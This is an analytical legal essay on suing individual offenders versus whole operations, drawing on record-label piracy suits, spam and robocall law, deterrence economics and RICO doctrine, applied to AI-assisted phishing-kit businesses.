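# Liability for Individual Acts and Liability for Operations at Scale: Lessons from Spam, Robocalls and Piracy for AI-Enabled Harm

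## What does it mean to target acts rather than operations?

With spam, illegal robocalls, online piracy and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card numbers), one person can commit the same wrong millions of times at almost no cost per attempt. Each call or message does little harm, but the total harm is large. Scammers took more than $16 billion from American consumers in one year, according to FBI figures in Axios' *Google sues China-based scam operators flooding Americans' phones* (2025).

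Legislators and courts can impose liability at two broad levels. Act-level liability holds one person responsible for one wrongful act, such as a single call or upload. Operation-level liability falls on the organisation behind many acts, or on the services it depends on. Most experience with both comes from the United States, and it now bears on AI. *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* (Swift, 2026) describes a case against a China-based network known as Outsider, which allegedly let criminals run AI-generated phishing campaigns for as little as $88 a week.

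### One text message and the people behind it

In one scam, a text message about an unpaid road toll links to a copy of a toll agency's website, and drivers who enter a card number there give it to thieves. Google's *A dual strategy*, which announces a lawsuit against a service called Lighthouse, describes this scam using the American toll brand E-ZPass as an example.

Whoever sent the text probably did not build the website. According to Google, Lighthouse and Outsider rented out phishing kits, ready-made software for building fake websites that collect passwords and card numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini*, quotes a report that Outsider offered nearly 300 templates through the messaging app Telegram, along with instructions for using Google's Gemini AI to imitate the sites of Google, YouTube and government agencies. The operator is the person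 or group running the core of such a business, and an affiliate is a customer who uses the operator's tools to reach victims, either earning a commission or paying a fee.

Google alleges in its complaint that the Lighthouse operation divides the work further, among five groups (Krebs on Security, 2025). Developers supply the software, data brokers supply lists of targets, and spammers provide the tools for sending texts in volume. A theft group turns stolen details into money, and administrators run the Telegram channels and recruit new members. The real divisions may be less clear, because a plaintiff who wants a court to see one enterprise has a reason to describe it as neatly organised.

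The toll scam also depends on lawful intermediaries, which are companies whose ordinary services an offender uses. Most of them will not know they took part.

| Participant | Part in the toll scam | Legal route to that participant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affiliate | Rents the kit and sends the texts | A suit or fine for each text |
| Operator | Builds the kit, rents it out, recruits | A suit against the enterprise as a whole |
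| Phone company | Carries the texts | Liability if at fault; a duty to block or trace |
| Domain registrar | Sells the fake site's web address | Liability if at fault; an order to suspend the address |
| Bank | Holds the account that receives the money | Liability if at fault; a duty to verify customers |
| Platform | Hosts the recruiting channel, or supplies the AI tool | Liability if at fault; a duty to remove offenders |

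### Four legal designs

A civil cause of action is a set of facts that entitles someone to sue, for instance that the defendant sent an unlawful text to the claimant's phone. Normally a successful claimant recovers the losses they can prove. The provable loss from a nuisance text is close to zero, so hardly anyone would sue over one. Legislatures therefore sometimes provide statutory damages, a sum per violation, fixed by law, that the defendant owes without proof of actual loss. A court can also grant an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it, and can punish a defendant who disobeys.

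The simplest use of these tools is to sue or fine individual offenders. The claimant or regulator identifies a sender, counts the texts and multiplies by the damages or fine for each one. They don't have to find out who wrote the kit.

In a suit against an enterprise, the plaintiff treats the developers, spammers and thieves as members of one organization. American plaintiffs mainly bring such suits under RICO, the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970, which punishes running an enterprise through a pattern of listed crimes. The plaintiff must prove how the participants were connected, so Google alleges that none of Lighthouse's schemes could make money without cooperation among the members.

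Fault-based liability of intermediaries is a form of secondary liability, which is one party's liability for another's wrong. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) separates a strict version from a duty-based one. An employer is strictly liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, however careful the employer was. Under a duty-based rule such as negligence, the second party is liable only for its own failure to act properly. Claims against carriers, hosts and platforms mostly depend on fault, typically on what the company knew and what it did next. Many of these companies also have statutory protection. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman and Posner, 2004) distinguishes immunities, which remove liability outright, from safe harbours, which remove it only for companies that take specified precautions, such as quickly disabling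 access to infringing files.

Regulatory duties on intermediaries apply earlier than fault-based liability. A regulator requires a phone company to trace calls, or a bank to verify its customers' identities (a know-your-customer duty), and can punish the company for failing to do so. No victim has to connect a particular text to a particular loss. Regulatory duties and fault-based liability are easy to confuse in practice, because a breach of the duty may also be evidence of fault in a private suit.

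These designs can be combined. When Google sued Outsider, it also called for new federal legislation, coordinated with the FBI, and kept working with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon to block the phishing texts, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Sues Chinese Threat Group Using Gemini AI in Phishing Scams* (2026).

### When a penalty deters

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which holds that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. That expected benefit falls as the probability of conviction or the size of the punishment rises. Raising the probability is expensive because it takes police, judges and juries, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one person to another. Becker therefore concluded that, for offenders who care only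 about the average outcome, the state does best to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the fine until the product of the two is high enough.

Statutory damages per call fit the same reasoning, that a heavy penalty can make up for a low chance of being caught. Few callers will ever face a judge, but those who do will owe very large sums. Becker added, however, that offenders seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means that they like risk, and the best policy for such offenders keeps the chance of conviction well above zero.

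A more damaging problem is that people cannot pay more than they have. A defendant with too few reachable assets to pay what a court orders is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how this affects the care people take to prevent accidents. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they will never pay the other $70,000. In the model, people who are liable for every accident they cause take more care as their assets rise, and those with very little take none.

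Being hard to catch and being unable to pay are different troubles, though writers have often run them together. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose keeping the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches, apart from the judgment-proof one. Both belong in the condition for deterrence. A penalty deters only if

p × min(S, A) > g

where p is the chance that the offender gets caught and has to pay, S is the penalty, A is the value of the assets that a court or regulator can reach, and g is the gain from the offence. The term min(S, A) is whichever of the two is smaller.

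In a hypothetical example, a caller makes 10 million illegal calls and earns $100,000. Damages are $500 a call, so S is $5 billion. The caller's reachable assets are $50,000, and p is 5%. The expected loss is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, against a gain of $100,000. Increasing the damages tenfold, to $5,000 a call, raises S to $50 billion, but the expected loss is still $2,500.

The same figures show what happens as the caller makes more calls, assuming each call earns one cent and the chance of paying stays at 5%.

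| Calls made | Gain | Penalty on paper | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $1 | $50,000 | $2,500 |
| 1,000 | $10 | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| 250,000 | $2,500 | $125 million | $2,500 |
| 10 million | $100,000 | $5 billion | $2,500 |

After the hundredth call, the penalties have used up everything the caller owns, so further calls add no legal risk. The business is profitable from 250,000 calls onward. The rule therefore deters small nuisance callers, who had little to gain anyway, but not mass callers.

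A bigger campaign attracts more attention, which should raise p. But even if the 10-million-call campaign led to certain judgment, the caller would lose $50,000 and still come out $50,000 ahead. At a 5% chance of paying, the penalty would deter only if reachable assets exceeded $2 million. The condition also leaves out prison, which Shavell lists among the remedies for people with nothing to lose financially. But imprisonment is costly, and the state must first have the offender in custody.

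### Why operations are hard to reach

Divided labour is part of the difficulty. The developer of a kit never sends a text, so a penalty per text may not touch the developer at all. The sender, who has committed all the countable acts, may be the poorest and least skilled person in the scheme. Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) reports Google's allegation that Outsider's service was usable by criminals with little or no technical expertise. Such people are easy to replace. If a court ruins one affiliate who rents a kit at $88 a week, the operator loses $88 a week until the next one signs up. (How much affiliates really earn, and who supplies them, are questions about the economics of affiliate programmes.)

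Anonymity lowers p, because a plaintiff has to identify who is behind an account before collecting anything. Operating from abroad lowers both p and A, because the operator may never come before an American court, and a judgment against someone whose money is abroad may be worth little.

Some mass wrongdoing has no operation behind it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, points out that large-scale copyright infringers once needed a business model because copying and distribution took real investment, and that the internet then made mass infringement possible through small favours among friends and strangers. A suit against an enterprise has little to target in such cases. Phishing kits seem to have moved fraud in the opposite direction, towards a paid service with central operators, customers and a price list. Those operators may be out of reach, but they buy services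 from other people.

### Gatekeepers

Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem include extending liability to parties who have assets and some control over the wrongdoer. He also lists direct safety regulation, but warns that the regulator must be able to write a sensible rule. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) developed the first remedy for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The standard examples were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

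Zittrain lists Kraakman's four tests for gatekeeper liability. First, the misconduct must be serious and beyond the reach of practicable penalties. Second, private incentives to stop it must be missing or too weak. Third, the gatekeeper must be able to prevent it reliably, even if wrongdoers would rather go elsewhere. Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost. The toll scam easily passes the first test, for the reasons in the arithmetic above. The third is much harder to pass. A registrar that refuses a scammer achieves little if a hundred others will sell the same kind of address, but a refusal may end the campaign if the service is a chokepoint, with few suppliers.

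Kraakman also distinguished the roles a gatekeeper can play. A bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test, a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, and a chaperone watches over a client in a long relationship. Phone companies and registrars each have millions of customers, so they could hardly act as chaperones. Banks already act as whistleblowers when they report suspicious transactions.

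Lichtman and Posner applied this reasoning to internet providers and computer viruses. People who write malicious code are almost impossible to track and usually cannot pay for the damage, while providers control the point at which the code enters the public network. The common objection to provider liability, which they attribute to the legal scholar Neal Katyal among others, is that a provider earns little from any one subscriber and will cut off anyone who seems risky. Lichtman and Posner answer that other businesses also create benefits they cannot charge for. Restaurants bring customers to neighbouring businesses, for example, but must still follow the health code. If liability drives out too many marginal subscribers, they argue, the government should subsidise access. That answer is economically sound, but the subsidy would need a separate political decision, and the excluded customers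 would have no access in the meantime.

Banking offers evidence that the worry is real. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, cites banks that withdrew from Caribbean countries rather than risk handling laundered money. Huang also describes a race in which competing gatekeepers tighten their checks, partly to push bad customers towards each other, and both spend more than is useful.

Huang also finds that the designs affect one another. Suppose the state raises the sanctions on offenders and spends less on catching them, as Becker's arithmetic implies it should. It then catches fewer offenders and identifies fewer of the companies that failed to stop them. A gatekeeper that is liable only for customers whom someone else has caught therefore has less reason to screen. Enormous but rarely collected damages against individual callers could likewise weaken carriers' incentive to screen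 them, unless a regulator can punish carriers directly for failing to do so.

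## What do lawsuits and fines against individual offenders achieve?

American record labels, social networks and regulators have all tried to stop mass wrongdoing by suing or fining individual offenders. Enough years have passed to compare the amounts courts and agencies ordered with the amounts offenders paid.

### The record labels' campaign

The record labels turned to suing individual users after suits against software companies had failed to stop piracy. Napster, the first popular program for swapping music files, ran on a peer-to-peer network, in which users copy files directly from each other's computers. But Napster's own servers kept the list of who had which song, so the labels had one company to sue, and Napster shut the network down in July 2001. Many of the programs that replaced it worked without central servers, and some ended up with obscure offshore owners, as Bachmann recounts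 in *Lesson Spurned* (2007). On September 8, 2003, the labels sued 261 users in an effort coordinated by their trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2008), a digital rights group that opposed the labels in court, describes how the labels found people to sue. Investigators ran the same software as the file sharers, searched for the labels' songs and noted the internet (IP) address of each computer offering them. They were after uploaders, not people who only downloaded. IP addresses don't include names, so the labels needed internet providers to identify the subscribers. At first they relied on a 1998 law that seemed to let them demand names without filing a lawsuit, but the provider Verizon challenged this and won on appeal in December 2003. From then on, the labels had to sue an unnamed "John Doe" first and ask the court's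 permission to get the name. This didn't slow them down much, and they still filed 5,460 suits in 2004.

Record labels sued about 35,000 people before they gave up in 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Music industry stops suing song swappers*. Nearly all settled, for about $3,500 on average, because defending a case cost more. If everyone sued had paid that average, the labels would have collected around $120 million. Their legal costs exceeded what they actually took in.

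Music downloaders had a very small chance of being sued. About 35 million Americans were downloading music in the spring of 2003, so 35,000 suits over five years is roughly one per thousand downloaders. At $3,500 a settlement, the average expected cost was $3.50 a person. Uploaders were a smaller group, so they were somewhat more likely to be sued. The deterrence condition multiplies the chance of paying by what the offender can pay, and by that measure such a campaign should have deterred almost nobody who calculated the expected cost.

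Large verdicts could make the risk to file sharers look bigger than it was. Under US copyright law, a jury can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a single mother of two in Minnesota, refused to settle a claim over 24 songs and became the first file sharer to face a jury. VanHofwegen's *Capitol Records, Inc. v. Thomas-Rasset* sets out the awards that followed.

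| Decision | Total | Per song |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First jury, 2007 | $222,000 | $9,250 |
| Second jury, 2009 | $1,920,000 | $80,000 |
| Judge's reduction, 2010 | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| Third jury, 2010 | $1,500,000 | $62,500 |
| Judge's reduction, 2011 | $54,000 | $2,250 |
| Appeals court, 2012 | $222,000 | $9,250 |

The judge ordered the second trial because of a faulty jury instruction, and the labels chose a third trial rather than accept $54,000. After that trial, the judge ruled that $54,000 was the most the Constitution allowed. The Eighth Circuit (2012), the federal appeals court for the region, disagreed, restored the first award and widened an injunction against her. That award had very little to do with the value of the 24 songs, but it was more than 60 times the average settlement, which gave other defendants a good reason to settle.

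### Did the suits change what people did?

At first, the recording industry's lawsuits against individual file sharers seemed to reduce downloading. Pew Research Center's *The RIAA lawsuits against online music file sharers* (2004) reports that the share of American internet users who downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% by the end of the year. A fifth of those still downloading or sharing files said they did so less often because of the suits. Pew warned that some people may just have stopped admitting to downloading. But comScore, which tracks what a panel of consumers actually runs on their computers, also recorded declines. Between November 2002 and November 2003, the number of people using Kazaa, one of the main file-sharing programs, fell by 15%. Grokster lost 59% of its users, WinMX 25% and BearShare 9%. Part of the drop in Pew's survey was therefore real, but Kazaa's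 decline was much smaller than the survey's fall of about half.

Some of the decline also came before the first mass suits. A survey by the market researcher NPD found that households acquiring music files fell from 14.5 million in April 2003 to 10.4 million in June, CNN (2003) reported. By then the labels had sued only four students, though they had won an initial ruling against Verizon and were getting a lot of press coverage. The threat of suits may have caused the drop, or students may have gone home for the summer. Among people who kept downloading, the average rose from 59 files a month to 63, according to Out-Law News, and NPD's analyst concluded that the legal tactics mostly affected lighter downloaders. The average would rise if the lightest users dropped out, even if no one downloaded more.

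The lawsuits' effect on music downloading faded. Bachmann compared three Pew surveys and found that the share of internet users who downloaded music was back up to 22% by early 2005. The labels were suing over uploading, but the share of users who shared files from their own computers barely changed during 2003 and then rose to 24%, above the 21% from before the campaign. People with the least internet experience were the most easily deterred. Their rate of music downloading fell from 28% to 13% and recovered by only five points. Among people who had been online for seven years or more, file sharing rose from 20% to 27% over the same months of 2003.

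The survey questions didn't separate legal files from illegal ones, and some of the rebound probably came from paid services like iTunes. Only 26% of those who had quit said they did so because they feared trouble or lawsuits, and 10% because they had decided it was wrong, but just 142 people answered that question.

Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked users' behavior rather than surveying them, which avoided the problem of dishonest answers. They followed 2,056 Kazaa users, drawn from the 6,000 most active, through the period of legal threats. Users cut back at first, and those who shared a lot of files reacted differently from those who shared fewer. But plenty of music stayed available throughout. That matters more than the number of people sharing, because one person offering a song can supply everyone who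 wants it, so scaring off half the uploaders does not remove half the songs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested that the industry might do better to try new business models than to sue potential customers.

When the RIAA stopped suing individual file sharers, it said the suits had raised awareness and kept the number of illegal sharers in check while the legal market grew. Sales of digital tracks passed one billion in 2008, but EFF wrote that year that peer-to-peer downloading was more popular than ever. Both could be right, because piracy may have grown and still been lower than it would have been without the suits. Nobody had a comparable country without lawsuits to check against. The RIAA then asked internet providers to warn infringers and cut off those who ignored the warnings. Its chairman, Mitch Bainwol, said it had sent more notices in a few months than in five years of lawsuits.

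### Who still sues downloaders

Most copyright owners have stopped suing individuals. Judges refused to let them sue hundreds or thousands of people in a single case, so they must now pay a separate filing fee for each defendant, and a court ruled that an IP address alone is not enough evidence. Most such suits now concern the peer-to-peer system BitTorrent. According to TorrentFreak's *Lawsuits Continue to Put U.S. BitTorrent Pirates in a Financial Hurt Locker*, the only prolific plaintiff left in those cases is Strike 3 Holdings, an adult film company.

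Strike 3 filed 4,088 suits in 2025, up from 3,932 in 2024, and has filed more than 20,000 since 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3's Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025*. Its suits make up more than half of all US copyright suits in recent years. The pace seems to have held in 2026. Russell Firm IP's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Lawsuits* (2026), a law firm's post aimed at defendants, reports over 100 new cases in one week of April.

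Strike 3 uses the same procedure as the labels, and most of its cases settle for a few thousand dollars. People who ignore the suit can face default judgments (judgments against a defendant who doesn't defend the case) of up to $97,500. Lawyers estimate that Strike 3 makes $15 million to $20 million a year this way, according to Courthouse News' *Porno pirates are thrust of copyright debate* (2025). That would be roughly $3,700 to $4,900 for each suit it filed in 2024, about what the labels got. The labels lost money on their suits, but Strike 3 has an advantage over them because few people want their name in a public court record next to the titles of its films.

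In 2018 a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, accused Strike 3 of using the court for a "high-tech shakedown". The law professor Eric Goldman thinks too many of its targets are innocent. Justin Hughes, another law professor, answers that nobody has enough evidence for trial when they send a demand letter, and that the evidence comes out later in the case. That's a fair point about litigation in general, but it's unclear whether any of the 2024 cases went to trial, so in most cases the evidence never comes out.

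### Spam and the billion-dollar spammers

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 regulates commercial email but doesn't ban it. A company may email strangers if the sender details are true, the subject line isn't deceptive and there is a working way to opt out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), some other federal regulators, state attorneys general and providers of internet access that spam has harmed can enforce the Act, but recipients can't. A California law would have let recipients claim $1,000 a message, but the Act overrode it before it took effect and left states able to apply their own laws only to false or deceptive email.

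The usual justification for letting providers sue, but not recipients, is that providers bear the measurable cost of spam in storage, bandwidth and filtering, while millions of recipients with small claims would mostly sue legitimate marketers. Courts have enforced this limit. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit by a man who ran a small email service, collected spam on purpose and lived off the settlements. The court held that he had not suffered the kind of harm that providers suffer.

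Facebook did qualify as a provider, and it won two of the largest awards ever made in spam cases. In 2008 a federal court in California ordered Adam Guerbuez, of Montreal, who had not defended the case, to pay the company $873 million for more than four million messages, or about $200 a message. Facebook said from the start that it did not expect to collect much. A Quebec court recognised the judgment in 2010, by which time it came to roughly a billion Canadian dollars, but Guerbuez had declared bankruptcy.

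Sanford Wallace was already a notorious spammer when Facebook won $711 million against him in 2009, also by default. MySpace had won about $230 million from him and a partner the year before, but he kept spamming. A criminal case finally stopped him, based partly on his contempt of the court orders that Facebook had obtained. In 2016 a judge sentenced him to two and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay about $310,000, less than 0.05% of Facebook's civil award.

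Neither award had much effect as a debt. But the Wallace case shows that a civil suit against a persistent offender can be more useful as a way to get an injunction, because someone with nothing to lose financially can still go to prison for violating it.

### Robocalls

Unlike CAN-SPAM, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) lets the person who received the call sue. For an illegal prerecorded or autodialled call, the recipient can claim the actual loss or $500, whichever is greater, and a judge can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. Few people would go to court over one call, even for $1,500, but the claims are nearly identical, so lawyers can combine them into a class action, in which a few claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

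Class action lawyers normally pay the costs themselves and take a share of what they recover. They therefore need a defendant who can pay, and call records that show who belongs to the class. A real company in the United States usually has both the money and the records. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, people on the national do-not-call list sued over 51,119 sales calls for satellite television. A small contractor selling Dish subscriptions had made the calls, but the class sued Dish. A jury awarded $400 a call in 2017, the judge tripled the award to about $61 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2019.

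Damages on this scale raise the same constitutional question as the Thomas-Rasset verdicts. In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus, a seller of diet products, had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, which came to $925 million at the minimum of $500 each. In 2022 the appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether such a large sum was constitutional when the calls did so little provable harm.

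These lawsuits and fines do little about fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) cites research suggesting that a large proportion of illegal robocalls, perhaps most, come from overseas. These callers fake their numbers, and a lawyer working for a share of the proceeds has no reason to pursue them. Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, and robotexts were the most common way those scammers made contact.

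The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees phone companies, can fine callers but can't go to court to collect. It has to refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, which often can't find the caller or has more important cases. In 2023, neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed that year. Fines imposed late in the year could hardly have been paid by the end of it, but the longer record is no better. Between January 2018 and November 2023, the FCC referred nine cases, and the department actively pursued two of them.

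The department's results in 2024 were out of proportion to the number of calls involved. The Congressional Research Service credits it with recovering $9.9 million from an Idaho resident who had made thousands of calls under false numbers. A company that had facilitated billions of illegal robocalls agreed to a $10 million penalty but was excused from paying because it didn't have the money.

One bill before Congress would raise the fines for certain violations. On this record, that would change very little, because callers rarely pay the fines they already owe. Letting the FCC collect its own fines, another option the Congressional Research Service lists, would be more useful. Callers with money would be more likely to have to pay, though the change would do nothing about callers who are broke or abroad.

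### What individual liability does well

The case for suing individuals is better than these numbers make it look. Of the four designs, only this one takes the money from the wrongdoer, and the money sometimes goes to the victim. A TCPA claimant can get $500 for a call that took a minute of their time, while a fine goes to the Treasury.

A private right of action also leaves the decision to sue with the victim. Someone who keeps getting illegal robocalls can sue even if the Justice Department doesn't consider the case important. So can the victim of a sexual deepfake, whose maker may be a classmate or a former partner. Under CAN-SPAM, by contrast, spam recipients have no federal claim of their own and must rely on others to sue.

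Fault is also simpler to establish, at least in principle, because a court has to decide only whether this person made this call, not what a phone company should have known about one customer among millions. Lawful users should lose nothing either, because nobody closes their accounts as a precaution, as some banks did when they pulled out of Caribbean countries over money-laundering risks.

That argument looks weakest for file sharing. An IP address points to whoever pays for the connection, who may be the parent or flatmate of the person responsible. EFF lists people the labels sued by mistake, including a woman who had died months earlier and a grandmother with a Macintosh who was accused of using a Windows-only program. The labels dropped those cases. An unknown number of other innocent people presumably paid, because $3,500 was cheaper than a lawyer.

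Liability for individual acts works when the plaintiff can identify the offender, the offender has something to lose, and a local court can reach them. Dish met all three conditions, and so did most of the parents and students who settled with the labels. News of a lawsuit might also frighten such people, which fits the finding that the least experienced users were the quickest to stop downloading. The sender of a toll-scam text is a much worse target. A victim would first have to identify the sender, and might well end up with a judgment against someone in another country who rented a phishing kit and has no money.

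## How does RICO treat many acts as one operation?

In principle, a driver who loses money to a toll-scam text can use RICO to sue the people behind the phishing kit as well as the sender. Congress passed the Act mainly to target the Mafia, whose bosses ordered crimes that others committed.

As the Supreme Court explained in *H. J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co.* (1989), RICO prohibits investing the proceeds of racketeering in a business (section 1962(a)), taking over a business through racketeering (1962(b)), conducting an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering (1962(c)), and conspiring to do any of these (1962(d)). Fraud suits rely mainly on 1962(c). The plaintiff must prove that an enterprise existed, that the defendant helped conduct its affairs through a pattern of listed crimes, and that those crimes injured the plaintiff's business or property.

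Suppose a seller outside the United States rents out a kit for building fake toll-payment sites, and a broker sells lists of American phone numbers. Five hundred affiliates, who have never met, each rent the kit, buy a list and send 10,000 texts. Each affiliate takes $400 from each of 20 drivers, so 10,000 drivers lose $4 million in total. One driver sues the seller, the broker and all the affiliates.

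The result depends on how the seller does business. In a rental version, the seller charges $100 a month for the software and takes no further interest in it. In a managed version, the seller hosts every fake site, keeps 20% of the stolen money, gives each affiliate its own territory and pays the broker a share of the takings.

### Which online offences count

The crimes that can form a RICO pattern are called predicate acts. The list in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* includes murder, arson, bribery in sport, and the main phishing and piracy crimes, but not the spam and robocall offences.

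| Conduct | Offence | Predicate act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tricking someone out of money by text, email or phone | Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | Yes |
| Stealing or trading card numbers | Access-device fraud (18 U.S.C. 1029) | Yes |
| Serious, wilful piracy | Criminal copyright infringement (18 U.S.C. 2319) | Yes |
| Selling under a counterfeit brand | Trafficking in counterfeit goods or services (18 U.S.C. 2320) | Yes |
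| Bulk email with forged sender details | The spam crime (18 U.S.C. 1037) | No |
| Illegal robocalls | The TCPA (47 U.S.C. 227) | No |

Wire fraud is the main predicate act here. A wire fraud scheme doesn't have to succeed, so each of the 5 million toll texts could be a predicate act, including those that nobody answered. The affiliates commit the fraud, but federal criminal law treats someone who knowingly helps with a wire fraud as guilty of it too. A seller who knows what the toll kit is for could therefore have committed predicate acts without sending a text.

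An unwanted call alone is not enough for RICO. The sales calls that cost Dish Network $61 million broke the TCPA, but an honest offer of satellite television isn't wire fraud. Similarly, forging the sender's details on spam may be a crime, but a RICO plaintiff would have to show that the emails were part of a scheme to take money or property. RICO's list of offences also includes a separate set of terrorism-related offences, which covers some damaging computer attacks but not spam or robocalls.

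Congress added criminal copyright infringement to the list of crimes that can support a RICO claim in 1996. The crime covers wilful copying for profit, and some wilful copying without profit if the works are worth more than $1,000 in total. Some of the file sharers sued by the record labels may have committed this crime, but a RICO claim against them would still have failed because they had no enterprise.

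### What makes a group an enterprise

An enterprise can be a company or any "group of individuals associated in fact". The leading case on informal groups is the Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United States* (2009). Edmund Boyle belonged to a loose gang that stole cash from banks' night-deposit boxes in the 1990s. Its core members committed more than 30 thefts between 1991 and 1994. They met before each theft to assign tasks and usually split the money afterwards, but they seem to have had no leader or long-term plan.

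Boyle argued that an enterprise needs more structure than that, such as a hierarchy. The justices rejected his argument, seven to two. They required only a common purpose, relationships among the members, and enough time for the members to pursue that purpose. A group does not need a name, fixed roles, rules or regular meetings.

If several people commit the same kind of crime independently and without coordination, as most file sharers do, proving all their crimes doesn't prove a RICO enterprise.

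In dissent, Justice Stevens wrote that the majority had made the enterprise requirement almost meaningless, because a jury could now infer an enterprise whenever two people committed a series of crimes together. He would have required evidence of an organisation that existed apart from its crimes, such as a group that supplies goods or services to outsiders, since that takes more organisation than a run of thefts. A phishing-kit business would probably pass even his stricter test.

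### Hubs without a rim

It is much harder to show that the affiliates belong to the seller's enterprise and don't just buy from it. To decide this, courts often use an image from *Kotteakos v. United States*, a 1946 Supreme Court case about criminal conspiracy. A broker had arranged fraudulent loans for a number of clients, most of whom had nothing to do with each other. The Court compared them to the spokes of a wheel without a rim, and found several conspiracies rather than one because the clients were connected only through the broker.

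The same argument has defeated RICO claims. In a large insurance case, customers alleged that brokers steered business to favoured insurers, and described each broker and its insurers as a "hub and spokes" enterprise. According to Troutman's *District Court Dismisses All RICO Claims in Insurance Brokerage Antitrust Multi-District Litigation*, a law firm's account, the plaintiffs pointed out that the insurers all knew of each other. The judge replied that the biggest companies in one market would almost inevitably know of each other.

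An appeals court upheld most of that ruling in 2010, after *Boyle*, but revived the claim about one broker, Marsh. Insurers working with Marsh had allegedly submitted sham bids to help each other win customers. An insurer has little reason to lose on purpose unless it expects the others to do the same for it, so the sham bids supplied the missing rim connecting them.

In the rental version, the 500 affiliates have no rim, because none of them gains when another succeeds, and they may compete for the same drivers. The managed version is closer to the Marsh case. The seller's 20% cut is weak evidence of a rim because it ties each affiliate only to the seller. The territories are better evidence, since each affiliate has a reason to stay out of the others' territories if they stay out of its territory. The affiliates needn't have met, but the driver would need proof that they knew about the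 arrangement and relied on it.

Sales networks raise the same problem even when everyone is in contact with the company. *Successfully Fighting Plaintiffs RICO Claims Alleging an Illegal Pyramid Scheme*, by defence lawyers at Winston & Strawn, describes a suit against AdvoCare, which sold its products through distributors. The plaintiffs alleged that all the distributors formed an enterprise, and AdvoCare objected that the distributors had no common purpose.

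The driver could leave the affiliates out of the enterprise and allege that it consists of the seller and its programmers, plus the broker if the broker shares the proceeds, and that this group makes its money from fraud carried out by its customers. The driver would then not have to prove what 500 affiliates knew about each other, but would have to prove that the seller knowingly helped with the frauds. That is much easier if the seller hosted the sites and took a share of the proceeds than if it rented out software and ignored how customers used it.

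### A pattern of crimes

RICO requires at least two predicate acts within ten years, but two may not be enough. In *H. J. Inc.*, the Supreme Court considered a claim that a phone company had bribed members of a Minnesota commission to approve higher rates. The lower courts had dismissed the case because all the alleged bribes belonged to a single scheme. The justices reversed, holding that a pattern requires both relationship and continuity.

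Crimes are related if they have similar purposes, participants, victims or methods. Nearly identical texts sent with one kit easily meet this test. Continuity requires either a series of crimes over a substantial period or a threat that the crimes will go on. A few weeks or months is too short to count as a substantial period. The justices' example of a threat was a hoodlum who sells shopkeepers "insurance" against broken windows and promises to come back for the premium every month. A few such visits close together would be enough, because the threat has no end date.

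This matters for affiliates, who come and go. An affiliate who rents the kit for a weekend and then quits may not have committed a pattern of crimes alone. But if that weekend was part of a continuing criminal group's regular business, the threat of more crimes comes from the group. The enterprise element therefore also helps establish continuity, which is harder to prove against the driver without it.

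### Taking part in running it

Section 1962(c) applies to people who "conduct or participate" in the conduct of an enterprise's affairs. In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a RICO suit against accountants who had audited a farmers' cooperative. The accountants valued the cooperative's fuel plant at about $4.5 million, although its market value was at most $1.5 million, and did not tell the board that the cooperative was insolvent without the higher valuation. People who had lent the cooperative money sued the accountants after it went bankrupt.

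In *Reves*, the justices ruled for the accountants. A defendant must have some part in directing the enterprise's affairs, and helping the enterprise is not enough. Outsiders can be liable if they help to direct it. The justices also accepted that junior members who carry out management's orders operate the enterprise, but left open how far down the ranks liability extends. Nearly two decades later, Thomas (2012), in *How Does One Operate or Manage an Enterprise?*, noted that *Reves* had not fully defined its test.

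*Reves* gives companies that provide routine services a strong defence. Law360's *3 Ways Defendants Can Nip RICO Claims In the Bud* (2022), written by defence lawyers, quotes a ruling that treated opening bank accounts for members of an alleged enterprise as ordinary business. A registrar that sold the fake toll site's address or a phone company that carried the texts would have much the same defence.

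### Conspiracy

Some people whom *Reves* protects may still be liable for conspiracy under section 1962(d). In *Salinas v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that conspirators need not personally commit two predicate acts, or agree to, as long as they knew about the plan and agreed to further it. Under *Beck v. Prupis* (2000), private plaintiffs must also show that a racketeering act, not just any step in the conspiracy, caused their loss. The theft from the driver's card meets this requirement.

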